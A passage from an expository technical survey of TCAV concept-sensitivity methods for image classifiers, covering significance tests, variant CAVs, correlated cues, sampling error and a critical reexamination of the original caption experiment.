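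Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random, because a linear classifier always returns some boundary. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random pictures each time. A meaningful concept should give similar TCAV scores in every run. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the scores, with 0.5 as the null hypothesis:

*t* = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

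The analyst also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, here two. If the scores differ significantly from 0.5, the analyst treats the concept as related to the class, and otherwise discards the CAV.

The significance test guards against treating a high score as meaningful when it came from one chance draw of random pictures. In one layer of an image network, for example, the "dotted" concept had a high score for zebras, and the test removed it. With 500 runs, though, even a small difference from 0.5 can be significant. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, *t* is about 3.4 and the concept passes easily.

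A more serious problem is that every run uses the same concept examples. Suppose these are really 50 random pictures, tested in a layer where the logit is linear, and the CAV points from the average of each random set to the average of the "concept" set. Each run then scores 1 if the "concept" average lies further along the gradient than the random average, and 0 otherwise. If the "concept" average lies one standard deviation above the overall average for sets of this size, it lies further along than 84% of the random averages. The average score is then 0.84, *t* is about 21, and the meaningless concept passes. In this simplified setting, about nine in ten random "concepts" would pass, because the accidental features of the 50 pictures recur in every run.

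Published descriptions of the test also differ. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), Schrouff, Baur and colleagues noticed that TCAV's public code compares the concept's scores with scores from random CAVs, not with 0.5, and they followed the code after consulting its authors. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describe the test the same way. If each random CAV comes from two fresh random sets, this version has the same weakness, because the random CAVs' scores in the example above still average about 0.5, while the fixed set of 50 pictures averages 0.84.

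Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replaced the t-test with a permutation test. They keep the pictures and shuffle the labels that mark which ones show the concept, train a CAV on the shuffled labels, and compute its score. Repeating this 500 times shows what scores arise when the labels carry no information. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that lie at least as far from neutral as the real score:

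*p* = (number of shuffles with |score − 0.5| ≥ |real score − 0.5|) / (number of shuffles)

For a single test at the 0.05 level, the calculation can stop once 25 shuffles have matched the real score, because the concept can no longer pass. Pfau and colleagues argue that the t-test fails because scores from shuffled labels are not normally distributed and vary more than the test assumes. When they checked apparently irrelevant concepts, all of them passed the t-test and none passed the permutation test after correction.

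The 50 random pictures would rarely pass this test, because shuffling produces sets that are just as random. But the test can't identify meaningful concepts from TCAV scores in a linear layer. Every CAV there scores 0 or 1 (leaving aside sensitivities of exactly zero), so every shuffled score is as far from 0.5 as the real one. The p-value is 1 even for a concept that determines the output, because TCAV counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their sizes, which are needed to distinguish the real concept from the shuffled sets.

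Schrouff and colleagues apply a permutation test at an earlier step, to the linear classifier's accuracy. They train concept activation vectors (CAVs) on 100 resampled versions of the examples, each with 10 shuffles of the labels, and keep the concept if classifiers trained on shuffled labels are rarely as accurate as those trained on the real labels. Passing this test shows only that the layer encodes the concept. One can test the scores themselves by comparing them with scores from the CAVs trained on shuffled labels.

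### Relative CAVs

The random pictures also affect what a CAV means. If their activations in the cab example had clustered around (4, 0) instead of (1, 0), the CAV would have been (0, 1), the four concept sensitivities would have been 0, −1, −2 and −4, and the TCAV score would have been 0 instead of 0.75, even with the same network, captioned pictures and cabs. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that research has largely overlooked this dependence on a rather arbitrary choice. They also constructed an attack that changes a CAV to push the resulting scores towards 0 or 1.

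To compute a relative CAV, the analyst contrasts examples of the concept with examples of another concept instead of random pictures, for example brown hair with black hair. To test stripes, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier to separate striped pictures from a pool of dotted and meshed ones. Properties that all these pictures share, such as being close-ups of a surface, then contribute little to the CAV.

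The score for a relative CAV is the share of the class's inputs for which a tiny step away from the comparison concept and towards the concept of interest would raise the logit. A high score for stripes against dots could therefore mean that stripes raise the zebra logit, that dots lower it, or both. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV, so their scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. One concept will therefore look favourable to the class even if the network relies little on either.

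### Changing the direction

The remaining variants each change one part of the procedure. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) changes how the direction is found. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets of examples as well as possible, so it may use activations that are unrelated to the concept but help cancel out noise.

For example, suppose a caption adds 1 to *a*₁ and nothing to *a*₂, while the brightness of the picture adds the same varying amount to both. Bright pictures without captions can then have a higher *a*₁ than dark pictures with captions. The difference *a*₁ − *a*₂ removes the brightness and separates the two sets perfectly, so the classifier's CAV points along (1, −1). If the cab logit is *a*₁ + 2*a*₂, adding a caption raises it by 1. But when the CAV is scaled to length 1, the concept sensitivity along it is (1 − 2)/√2 ≈ −0.71 for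 every picture. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which suggests that captions lower the cab logit.

Pahde and colleagues' alternative is the pattern CAV. It comes from a regression in the opposite direction, which predicts each activation from the concept label instead of predicting the label from the activations. With a yes-or-no concept, this reduces to a difference of means:

pattern CAV ∝ average activations of concept examples − average activations of other examples

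In the example, brightness averages out if it is equally distributed in both sets, and the pattern CAV is (1, 0). The concept sensitivity is 1 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1. With a pattern CAV, the score is the share of inputs for which a tiny step along the line from the average non-concept example to the average concept example would raise the logit. (In their definition of the score, Pahde and colleagues count only inputs that contain the concept, whereas Kim and colleagues count all inputs of the class.)

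Pahde and colleagues found that classifier weights were better for detecting whether a concept was present, while pattern CAVs aligned better with the change in activations when they added the concept to a picture. They recommend classifier weights for applications that need to detect concepts and pattern CAVs for measuring sensitivity. But averaging removes only what is unrelated to the concept, so if most captioned examples also show cabs, the difference of means includes the cabs too.

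Several other methods give nearly the same direction as the pattern CAV. Schnoor and colleagues showed that FastCAV, which points from the average of all the examples to the average of the concept examples, is a rescaled pattern CAV and so gives the same TCAV score. They also showed that ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, approaches the pattern CAV as the penalty grows. With a classifier of this kind, the choice of penalty can therefore change the score.

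Some concepts vary by degree, such as the size of cell nuclei in a tissue sample. For these, *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) introduced a version that fits a linear regression to a numerical measure of the concept and uses the direction in which the measure increases most. The sensitivity is then the rate at which the output changes as the activations move towards those of larger nuclei. *ICON decomposition* calls this method "RCAV", but Pfau and colleagues use that abbreviation for a different method, their own Robust CAV.

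### Measuring the size of the effect

Concept sensitivity is a rate of change at a single point, so it can be a poor guide to what happens further away. Robust CAV takes a step of fixed length *d* along the CAV and measures the change in the class's probability:

*s*(*x*) = *p*(*f*(*x*) + *dv*) − *p*(*f*(*x*))

Here *p* is the probability that the rest of the network assigns to class *k*. For a single picture, *s*(*x*) is how much this probability would change if the layer's activations moved *d* units along the CAV. This score accounts for any nonlinearity after the layer, but a straight step may still poorly approximate how the concept changes the activations.

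For a whole class, Pfau and colleagues return to counting signs. They take the share of pictures whose change is zero or positive and subtract 0.5, so the score runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and they interpret 0 as irrelevance. A concept that has exactly no effect on any picture therefore gets the highest possible score, while TCAV's formula gives it the lowest. Such exact zeros should be rare in a trained network, but they show that neither formula represents "no effect" correctly.

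The step length has no natural unit. Pfau and colleagues used 10 in their main experiments and advise choosing a length that changes the probability by 0.001 to 0.1. In the cab example, where the centres of the two clusters are 5 units apart, a step of 10 would move a typical random picture well past the captioned ones. We may learn little about real captions from the output there.

Schrouff and colleagues started from a different weakness of the gradient. Once a network is nearly certain of a class, the gradient of the probability is close to zero, even if the caption is what made it certain. Integrated gradients, an existing method for scoring pixels, deals with this saturation by following a straight path from an uninformative starting point, the baseline, to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the path and multiplies it by the distance travelled. Schrouff and colleagues apply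 this to activations and a CAV, and call the result Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity. If *a* is the picture's activations and *a*′ the baseline's,

contribution = [(*a* − *a*′) · *v*] × [average of ∇*h* · *v* along the path from *a*′ to *a*]

The first bracket is how much further along the CAV the picture lies than the baseline. The second is the average sensitivity along the path from the baseline to the picture. Their product estimates how much of the difference in output between the two comes from movement along the CAV. Schrouff and colleagues score a class by averaging these contributions, so the score reflects their size.

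These measures can differ even in sign, as the four cabs show. The table takes (0, 0) as the baseline and uses logits throughout, although Robust CAV normally uses probabilities.

| Picture | Concept sensitivity | Change after a step of 2 | Contribution since baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.4 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.64 | 4.40 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.96 | 2.24 |
| D | −0.8 | −4.16 | 3.20 |
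| Class score | 0.75 | 0 | 3.18 |

Moving picture D's activations further along the CAV would lower the logit, but their movement from the baseline to their present values contributed 3.2 to it. Both results are correct. The further step shows whether adding a caption would help, and the comparison with the baseline shows what the existing caption contributed. A Robust CAV score of 0 for the class would suggest that the concept is irrelevant, even though the step changed every logit.

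The choice of baseline also affects what the score measures. Schrouff and colleagues tried black and white images, activations that leave the network maximally uncertain, and baselines that remove only the concept. One way to remove the concept is to move the picture's activations back along the CAV by a chosen distance λ. The contribution then simplifies to *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a* − λ*v*), which is a Robust CAV step taken backwards. With λ = 2, picture D's contribution is 0.96 instead of 3.2. Another way is to move the activations back to the classifier's boundary between "concept present" and "concept absent", so the distance depends on the picture.

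*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) uses integrated gradients differently. It averages a difference-of-means CAV over positions in the picture, which leaves one weight per feature map. Combining the feature maps with these weights gives a concept map, which shows where in the picture the network responds as it does to the concept examples. The method computes integrated gradients for every position in every feature map, starting from a baseline of zeros. It keeps only the positive values and scales them to total 1 for the class whose logit has risen most above the baseline, and proportionally less for the other classes. It then multiplies each value by its feature map's weight and by the concept map's value at that position, and adds up the results to get a score for the picture. The class score is the average over many pictures.

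The resulting score is the amount of positive evidence for the class that comes from image locations and feature maps associated with the concept. The method does not move activations along the CAV, so the score measures overlap rather than the effect of a change. Two concepts can both get credit for the same evidence. Suppose one feature map supplies 0.7 of the evidence and another 0.3, and both concepts cover the whole picture. A concept with weights of 1 and 0.2 gets 0.76, and one with weights of 0.5 and 1 gets 0.65. These scores add up to 1.41, although the total evidence is only 1. De Santis and colleagues therefore warn against adding scores together. The method also discards negative values, so it cannot show that a concept counts against a class.

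### Replacing the sign count with soft votes

TCAV assigns each picture a 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its sensitivity, so if the sensitivity is close to zero, a new set of examples that moves the CAV slightly can change the value. More examples make the CAV more stable, but they don't help if the true sensitivity is zero, because even a tiny error still determines the value. Averaging the TCAV scores of several CAVs reduces the variation. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* calls this average the multi-run TCAV score.

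If the number of examples is fixed, each of these CAVs is trained on fewer. Suppose a CAV trained on all the examples gives a picture a sensitivity that averages 0.4 standard deviations above zero and is positive in 66% of repetitions. If the analyst divides the examples among five CAVs, the standard deviation of each sensitivity grows by a factor of √5, and each is positive only 57% of the time. The picture's expected multi-run score is then 0.57, closer to 0.5 than before, although the network has not changed.

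Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, use all the examples for one CAV and replace the hard vote with a gradual one:

vote = Φ(α*S*(*x*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The parameter α sets its steepness. As α grows, the votes approach those of ordinary TCAV, and as it shrinks they all approach 0.5.

One choice of α reproduces the expected multi-run score with no greater variance. The other, which Schnoor and colleagues consider the most principled, divides each picture's sensitivity by its standard deviation *τ*(*x*), the amount by which it varies because the CAV comes from a limited sample of examples:

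α-TCAV = average over class-*k* inputs of Φ(*S*(*x*) / *τ*(*x*))

With this choice, each vote is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution and that both signs were equally likely beforehand. The class score is the average of these probabilities. In the cab example, if each coordinate of the CAV has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4, pictures A to D get votes of 0.93, 0.83, 0.67 and 0.36. The class score is then 0.70, compared with 0.75 from the hard votes.

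A score near 0.5 can occur because there are too few examples to determine the signs of the sensitivities, or because half of the sensitivities are clearly positive and half clearly negative. The soft votes also do not measure how strongly the network relies on a concept, because *τ*(*x*) shrinks as the number of examples grows, and even a tiny positive sensitivity eventually produces a vote close to 1.

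## What the mathematics says when cues are correlated

A network with two activations is enough to reproduce several known failures of concept scores. Let *o* be 1 when a picture shows a cab and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be 1 when it has a caption and 0 otherwise. The activations are

*a*₁ = *o* + noise

*a*₂ = *c* + noise

where the two noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 0.04. The cab logit is 2*a*₁. Adding a caption never changes it, so any score that indicates reliance on captions is a false positive, an appreciable score for a concept on which the network does not rely.

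### Signs without sizes

This logit is linear, with a gradient of (2, 0) for every picture, so any CAV gets a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Changing the logit to 2*a*₁ + 0.02*a*₂ makes the network rely very slightly on captions. The sensitivity is then 2 for a CAV that points exactly along the object direction, (1, 0), and 0.02 for one that points exactly along the caption direction, (0, 1). Both CAVs get a TCAV score of 1, although adding the cab raises the logit a hundred times as much as adding a caption.

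The result is exact for any layer followed only by linear steps. In a ResNet, this includes the output of the last convolutional block, which the network averages over positions before its final linear layer. This may explain a finding by Pahde and colleagues, who trained networks on FunnyBirds, synthetic pictures in which a single part of the bird, such as the beak, determines the class. They measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from 0.5. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, every kind of CAV they tried gave the maximum distance, even though the concepts were not well localised. If they took the activations after the block's last nonlinear step, even a random CAV would have given the maximum distance.

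In earlier layers the score can also fall between 0 and 1, but it measures how consistent the sign of the sensitivity is, not how large the sensitivity is. Suppose sensitivity to the object direction is 2 for 60% of cabs and −0.01 for the rest, while sensitivity to the caption direction is 0.02 for all of them. The object scores 0.6 and the caption scores 1.

Averaging the sensitivities instead of counting their signs would distinguish 2 from 0.02, but these values match the cues' effects on the logit only because each cue moves its activation by one unit. If adding a caption moved *a*₂ by 100 units, it would raise the logit by 2, but the sensitivity would still be 0.02. Measuring the size of the effect requires multiplying the sensitivity by the distance the concept moves the activations. The integrated scores of Schrouff and colleagues similarly multiply the sensitivity by the distance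 from a baseline.

### How another cue gets into the CAV

Return to the network with the logit 2*a*₁, which does not use captions at all. To test it, an analyst assembles an audit set, the annotated examples from which the scores are computed. Cabs appear in 80% of its captioned pictures and 20% of the others. The average activations are (0.8, 1) with captions and (0.2, 0) without, so

difference-of-means CAV = (0.8, 1) − (0.2, 0) = (0.6, 1)

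concept sensitivity = 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 1 = 1.2

Scaling the CAV to length 1 changes the sensitivity to 1.03. This sensitivity is positive for every picture, so "has a caption" gets a TCAV score of 1.

A linear classifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a linear discriminant divides each difference in means by the variance within the two groups when the activations are uncorrelated within each group, as they are here. Within each group, *a*₂ varies only through noise, so its variance is 0.04. *a*₁ has the same noise, but it also varies because some pictures in each group show a cab and others don't. This adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total variance of 0.20.

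discriminant CAV ∝ (0.6 / 0.20, 1 / 0.04) = (3, 25) ∝ (0.12, 1)

concept sensitivity = 2 × 0.12 = 0.24

The TCAV score is again 1. The classifier gives *a*₁ some weight because *a*₂ is noisy and a cab in the picture is further evidence that it has a caption. If the noise variance were a hundred times smaller, the sensitivity would drop to 0.003, but the score would still be 1.

For the difference of means, the calculation generalises to any number of cues:

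concept sensitivity = effect of the concept + sum over other cues of (difference in frequency × effect of that cue)

The effects here are changes in the logit, and the difference in frequency is between the concept examples and the rest. The second term, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias, can also hide real reliance. If captions raised the logit by 0.5, but cabs appeared in 20% of the captioned pictures and 80% of the others, the sensitivity would be 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 and the score would be 0.

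The formula assumes that the cues' contributions to the activations add together and that the rest of the network is linear, but the cues' directions need not be perpendicular. If the rest of the network is nonlinear, the CAV is still the same mixture of directions, but the sensitivity varies from picture to picture, and the bias may change its sign for only some pictures.

Such mixtures occur in real networks. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" in CelebA point in similar directions, since the two often appear together in pictures of men. *Explaining Explainability* calls a CAV entangled with a second concept when every example of the second concept lies further along the CAV than every non-example. This definition is strict. In the cab network, an uncaptioned cab lies 0.6 along the unscaled caption CAV and a captioned picture without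 a cab lies 1 along it, so the CAV does not count as entangled on an audit set that includes both kinds of picture, even though the score is already wrong. A practical check is to measure the angles between the CAVs of related concepts, as *Explaining Explainability* does with similarity matrices.

### Repairing the audit set or the CAV

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend fitting the CAV within one class, because otherwise it points towards a combination of the shortcut and the features that the task is about. If the analyst compares captioned cabs only with uncaptioned cabs, the difference of means is (0, 1) and the caption's sensitivity is zero.

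Fitting the CAV within a class removes only cues that are constant within that class. If captioned cabs are yellow more often than uncaptioned ones, the CAV still includes yellow. The method also needs enough cabs with and without captions, and a strong shortcut makes one kind scarce. With 99 captioned cabs and one uncaptioned cab, the CAV includes the peculiarities of the one uncaptioned picture.

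One can also compare examples within several classes and average the differences. Schnoor and colleagues did this with photographs of birds, whose attributes are more common in some species than in others. They computed one CAV from all the examples pooled and another by averaging the within-species differences, weighting each species equally. The fraction of pictures with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two. Pooling can therefore matter in practice, although neither CAV is a ground truth, because attributes can also be correlated within a species.

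*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* proposes changing the CAVs instead, with a penalty that pushes the directions of different concepts towards being perpendicular. In the cab network, if half of the pictures show cabs, the CAV for "cab" is (1, 0.6) and the one for "caption" is (0.6, 1), only 28 degrees apart. Turning both by the same amount until they are perpendicular recovers the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Turning only the caption CAV gives a caption direction of (−0.6, 1), with a sensitivity of −1.2 and a TCAV score of 0. Turning only the cab CAV leaves the caption score at 1. Requiring perpendicular directions does not determine which of these answers is right.

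Making the directions perpendicular may also remove a real overlap between them. Suppose that printing a caption on any picture raised *a*₁ by 0.3 as well as raising *a*₂ by 1. The logit would rise by 0.6, so the network would rely on captions. It would do so because the caption direction overlaps with the object direction, and a balanced audit set would preserve this overlap. The paper supports its method with experiments in which inserting or removing one concept had less effect on correlated ones. Perpendicular directions may be useful for that purpose even if the network's own directions are not perpendicular.

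### Weights against patterns

In the cab example, the classifier's weights gave a smaller error than the difference of means (the pattern CAV). Pahde and colleagues still prefer the pattern CAV for measuring sensitivity. Citing Haufe and colleagues' 2014 work on brain imaging, they argue that a linear classifier's weights reflect both the signal and whatever the classifier has to subtract to isolate it.

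Both kinds of error can occur in the same network. Suppose the picture's brightness adds the same random amount, with a variance of 0.16, to both activations. The discriminant now must also account for the correlation between the two activations. The table gives the sensitivity for "has a caption", with each CAV scaled so that its caption component is 1. The correct value is 0 in every row.

| Cabs in captioned / other examples | Shared brightness | Difference of means | Linear discriminant |
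| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% / 50% | no | 0 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | no | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 50% / 50% | yes | 0 | −0.71 |
| 80% / 20% | yes | 1.2 | −0.30 |

In the third row, *a*₁ carries no information about captions on its own, but the classifier still gives it a negative weight to cancel some of the brightness. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. In the last row, the two methods give TCAV scores of 1 and 0 for the same unused cue.

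Pahde and colleagues prove that this happens in general for two activations when only the first carries the concept. If a disturbance of variance 1 runs at an angle *τ* to the second axis, and each activation also has independent noise of variance *σ*², the direction with the least variance for a given separation is

(1, −sin *τ* cos *τ* / (*σ*² + cos² *τ*))

With *τ* = 45° and *σ*² = 0.04, this direction is (1, −0.93), 43 degrees from the true direction, (1, 0). The paper shows that logistic regression and support vector machines, two common linear classifiers, tend to produce such directions. In one of its examples, the network's logit was insensitive to the concept. The pattern CAV gave a sensitivity of zero throughout, but the classifier's CAV gave one that depended on the angle of the disturbance.

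They take that zero to correspond to a TCAV score of 0.5. But the formula gives an exact zero a score of 0. In practice, because this network was linear, small errors in the CAV would make the score either 0 or 1. It would be 0.5 only on average over many CAVs.

A classifier's weights also depend on the units of the activations. In the earlier example, *a*₁ was the caption plus the brightness, *a*₂ was the brightness alone, and the logit was *a*₁ + 2*a*₂. The classifier's CAV was (1, −1) and the caption scored 0. If we double the second activation and halve the weight that follows it, the network computes exactly the same outputs. The classifier now cancels the brightness by subtracting half of the doubled activation, so its CAV is (1, −0.5). The new gradient is (1, 1), so the sensitivity is positive and the caption scores 1. With the pattern CAV, the caption scores 1 in both cases.

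Pahde and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, multiplying an activation by *γ* divides its classifier weight by *γ* but multiplies the pattern by *γ*. Analysts often skip the precaution of putting all activations on the same scale. When the researchers did so in a VGG16, a convolutional network, the classifiers' CAVs moved closer to the true directions, but the pattern CAVs were still closer. The conditions favoured patterns because the researchers had planted the concepts themselves. In FunnyBirds, for instance, the parts that do not define the class are random, so there is little correlation to affect a difference of means.

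The choice between the difference of means and a classifier therefore depends on what else varies in the audit set. If the analyst has balanced the other cues that the network might use, the difference of means is better because disturbances average out. If not, a classifier may leak less, provided that the layer encodes the concept with little noise and no disturbance affects both cues. Those conditions are hard to check without already knowing the directions.

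### Credit for what two cues share

In the extreme case, every picture in the audit set shows both a caption and a cab or neither. The labels for "caption" are then identical to the labels for "cab". Any calculation from activations, gradients and labels has the same inputs for both concepts, so it must return the same result. For example, the difference-of-means CAV is (1, 1) and the sensitivity is 2 for both concepts, although the network relies on only one of them. More pictures of the same kind or a more flexible classifier cannot separate the two concepts. That requires pictures that show one cue without the other, outside knowledge of how the network encodes the cues, or a convention that treats the concepts differently.

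If the cues sometimes disagree, and the analyst has labels for both, a regression of the activations on the two sets of labels can separate them. With the 80% and 20% audit set it recovers (1, 0) for the cab and (0, 1) for the caption, apart from sampling error. The stronger the correlation *r* between the labels, the larger that error becomes. Its variance grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *r*²)

compared with uncorrelated labels. If half of the pictures have captions, the factor is 1.6 for the 80% and 20% split, where *r* = 0.6. When the cues agree in 99% of the pictures, *r* is 0.98 and the analyst needs about 25 times as many examples for the same precision. The regression also cannot correct for a cue that nobody has labelled.

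Many methods report shares of variance instead of directions, and they need a convention for dividing the variance that concepts share, even when the correlation is milder. The table divides the variance of the cab logit between the two concepts, ignoring noise, for a network that uses only the cab.

| Rule for sharing | *r* = 0.6: cab | *r* = 0.6: caption | *r* = 1: cab | *r* = 1: caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
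| What each explains alone | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| What each adds to the other | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strongest first, then the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |

Scores that examine one concept at a time, including TCAV, have the weakness described in the first row. *ICON decomposition* uses a version of the last rule. It divides the variance of a layer's activations, rather than of the logit, and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor. It also measures how much variance none of the concepts explains, which can indicate that a concept is missing.

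The strongest-first rule gives the right answer here because the caption has no effect on the logit. If the logit depended on both cues equally, each would explain 0.8 of the variance alone and add 0.2 to the other. A minute difference in the data would then decide which cue received a share of 0.8 and which received 0.2, even though their effects were the same. In the simulations that favour ICON, 85 of the 100 concepts had no influence on the network's representations, so a rule that denies credit to such concepts should do well. The rule's sparse answers call for more caution when a network combines several correlated cues.

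### Sampling error

The effects described so far would occur even with unlimited examples, but with a finite number the CAV also varies from one sample to the next. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that, under mild conditions, with a fixed set of concept examples and *N* random ones, the variance of a logistic-regression CAV (summed over its components) shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. The variance of each picture's concept sensitivity shrinks at the same rate. In experiments on image, tabular, text and combined image-text data, the variance of the CAVs followed this rule closely as *N* rose from 10 to 300, but the variance of the TCAV scores stayed roughly constant in most settings.

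The unstable votes of pictures whose sensitivity is close to zero explain the difference. In Schnoor and colleagues' model, a picture has a true sensitivity *μ*, and the estimate from *N* examples varies around it with a variance of *σ*²/*N*. The probability of a positive vote is

*p* = Φ(√*N* × *μ*/*σ*)

and the variance of the vote is *p*(1 − *p*).

| *μ*/*σ* | *N* = 10 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 10,000 |
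| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.235 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The variance of the sensitivity itself falls a thousandfold across each row. As *N* grows, a vote settles unless the true sensitivity is exactly zero, but a slightly positive sensitivity looks much the same as zero at any realistic *N*. The measured plateau between 10 and 300 examples can therefore occur without exact zeros. Averaging over more pictures of the class doesn't remove the noise either, because all their votes depend on the same CAV. With a linear logit the votes are all identical, so a thousand pictures give as noisy a score as one.

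The plateau doesn't always occur. In the bird experiment, Schnoor and colleagues increased the number of examples from 40 to 400, and the variance of the class scores fell for every method, including ordinary TCAV, though generally more slowly than 1/*N*.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends dividing a fixed number of random pictures among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For a neutral picture, meaning one with a true sensitivity of zero, averaging five runs reduces the variance of the vote from 0.25 to 0.05. The version of α-TCAV that matches this average has a variance of 0.032. The calibrated version, in which the vote is the probability that the sensitivity is positive, has a variance of 0.083, because the vote for a neutral picture is equally likely to take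 any value between 0 and 1. Using more examples per run does not reduce any of these variances. With a fixed α, the soft vote would converge to 0.5, but the analyst would have to decide how large a sensitivity can be and still count as neutral.

Low variance can also be falsely reassuring. The 1/*N* theorem covers only the random pictures, so chance peculiarities in a fixed set of concept examples remain, as they do in the significance test. Correlation in the audit set has a similar effect. Suppose cabs appear in 51% of captioned pictures and 49% of the others. With 50 pictures in each group, the difference-of-means CAV gives the caption, which the network doesn't use, a positive sensitivity in 57% of repetitions, only slightly above chance. With 10,000 in each group, it does so in 99.6%, and the caption scores 1 almost every time.

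Schnoor and colleagues saw a related effect with the birds. For some smoothed scores, the error measured against the species-balanced CAV rose modestly as the number of examples grew, because there was less sampling noise to obscure the difference between the pooled and balanced directions.

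## The caption experiment and its repetition with tags

The weights of the small networks in the previous section show which cues the logit depends on. Reading the weights this way is not practical for a trained image network, so Kim and colleagues tested TCAV by controlling the cues in the training pictures and then measuring how well each network performed with one cue removed.

### Printed captions

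The caption experiment used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word printed at the bottom. Four networks trained on these pictures, each with a different amount of caption noise, from none to 100%.

They define the noise parameter *p* as the probability that the caption agrees with the class, which contradicts their example, where every picture of a cab contains the word "cab" at *p* = 0. The example must be what they meant, because they describe *p* = 0 as having no noise. Mucsányi and colleagues retell the experiment with *p* as the probability that the caption disagrees with the picture, which fits the example.

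Kim and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out which cue it relied on. They concluded that the network used the image if its accuracy stayed high, and the caption if its accuracy fell. They call this an approximate ground truth.

They then computed TCAV scores for two kinds of concept, image and caption. They trained the image CAVs on ordinary pictures of each class, and the caption CAVs on captioned pictures after randomly shuffling all the pixels outside the caption so that no object was recognisable.

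For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy without captions and high TCAV scores for the image concept. Kim and colleagues concluded that the networks relied more on the image than on the caption at every noise level. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with caption noise, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept. The researchers concluded that the scores closely matched the ground truth.

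The cab result is weak evidence for this, because a score that was always high would have matched the accuracies just as well. The cucumber result is stronger evidence, because the score had to change from one network to the next. But there were only four networks, one per noise level, and a score unrelated to reliance would put four networks in the right order by chance one time in 24. Also, only the trends can be compared, not the values, because a network that guesses has an accuracy of 33%, while a concept with no consistent effect has a TCAV score of 0.5. The paper gives no statistical measure of agreement and leaves out zebras, one of the three classes.

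### What accuracy without captions measures

Testing a network without captions is a removal test, so it doesn't show which cue determines the output when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues would have counted the earlier example network, which adds 3 for the object and 10 for the caption, as relying on the image. They also describe no test with a caption and no object, so when they claimed that a network relied on the image more than the caption, they had separately measured only the image's contribution.

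The noise in the training data does not settle the question either. Suppose the random words came from a list of 1,000 that included the three class names. At 30% noise, the share of pictures whose caption names a wrong class would be

0.3 × 2/1,000 = 0.06%

or about one picture in 1,700. A network that always followed such captions would lose almost no training accuracy. If the replacements had come only from the other two class names, the share would have been 30%, and following the captions would have been costly. Kim and colleagues give "rabbit" as their example and do not describe the list, so we can't tell how often their networks had to choose between the cues.

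The inference is much safer at 100% noise, where a network that classifies new pictures well must be using the image. The doubts therefore concern the networks trained with little or no noise.

Pictures without captions were also unfamiliar to the networks, and unfamiliar edits can cause large errors. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an example in which researchers erased patches of a picture of a flatworm and a ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", apparently because of the pattern of the gaps. Removing a caption is less disruptive because it leaves an ordinary photograph, but the missing word may still affect a network's prediction.

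### Captions over shuffled pixels

The caption CAVs were trained on cleaner examples than an ordinary audit set often provides. Shuffling makes cabs unrecognisable, so recognisable vehicles are about as rare in the caption examples for "cab" as in those for "zebra", and the caption CAV can't pick up much of a vehicle's shape. In real captioned pictures from the noise-free training set, a cab would appear above every "cab" caption, and even a milder imbalance gave an unused caption a TCAV score of 1 in the previous section. The 2018 result is therefore evidence about TCAV with deliberately cleaned examples.

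Shuffling the pixels keeps their colours, though, so a shuffled picture of a yellow cab is still largely yellow. If the researchers printed "cab" on shuffled cabs and "cucumber" on shuffled cucumbers, colour was still correlated with the word. This could matter because networks relied on colour more than on other cues in the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues.

The comparison examples matter as well. Suppose they are intact photographs, a third of which show cabs, and that a visible cab adds 3 to the cab logit while the caption adds 0.5. None of the caption examples shows a recognisable cab, so with a difference-of-means CAV and a linear network,

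concept sensitivity = 0.5 + (0 − ⅓) × 3 = −0.5

The caption would get a TCAV score of 0 although it raises the logit. Using shuffled pictures without captions for comparison would avoid this error.

### Saliency maps and their raters

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could identify the more important cue from saliency maps, which mark each pixel of a picture by its estimated effect on the output. They made the maps with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many copies of the picture with random noise added.

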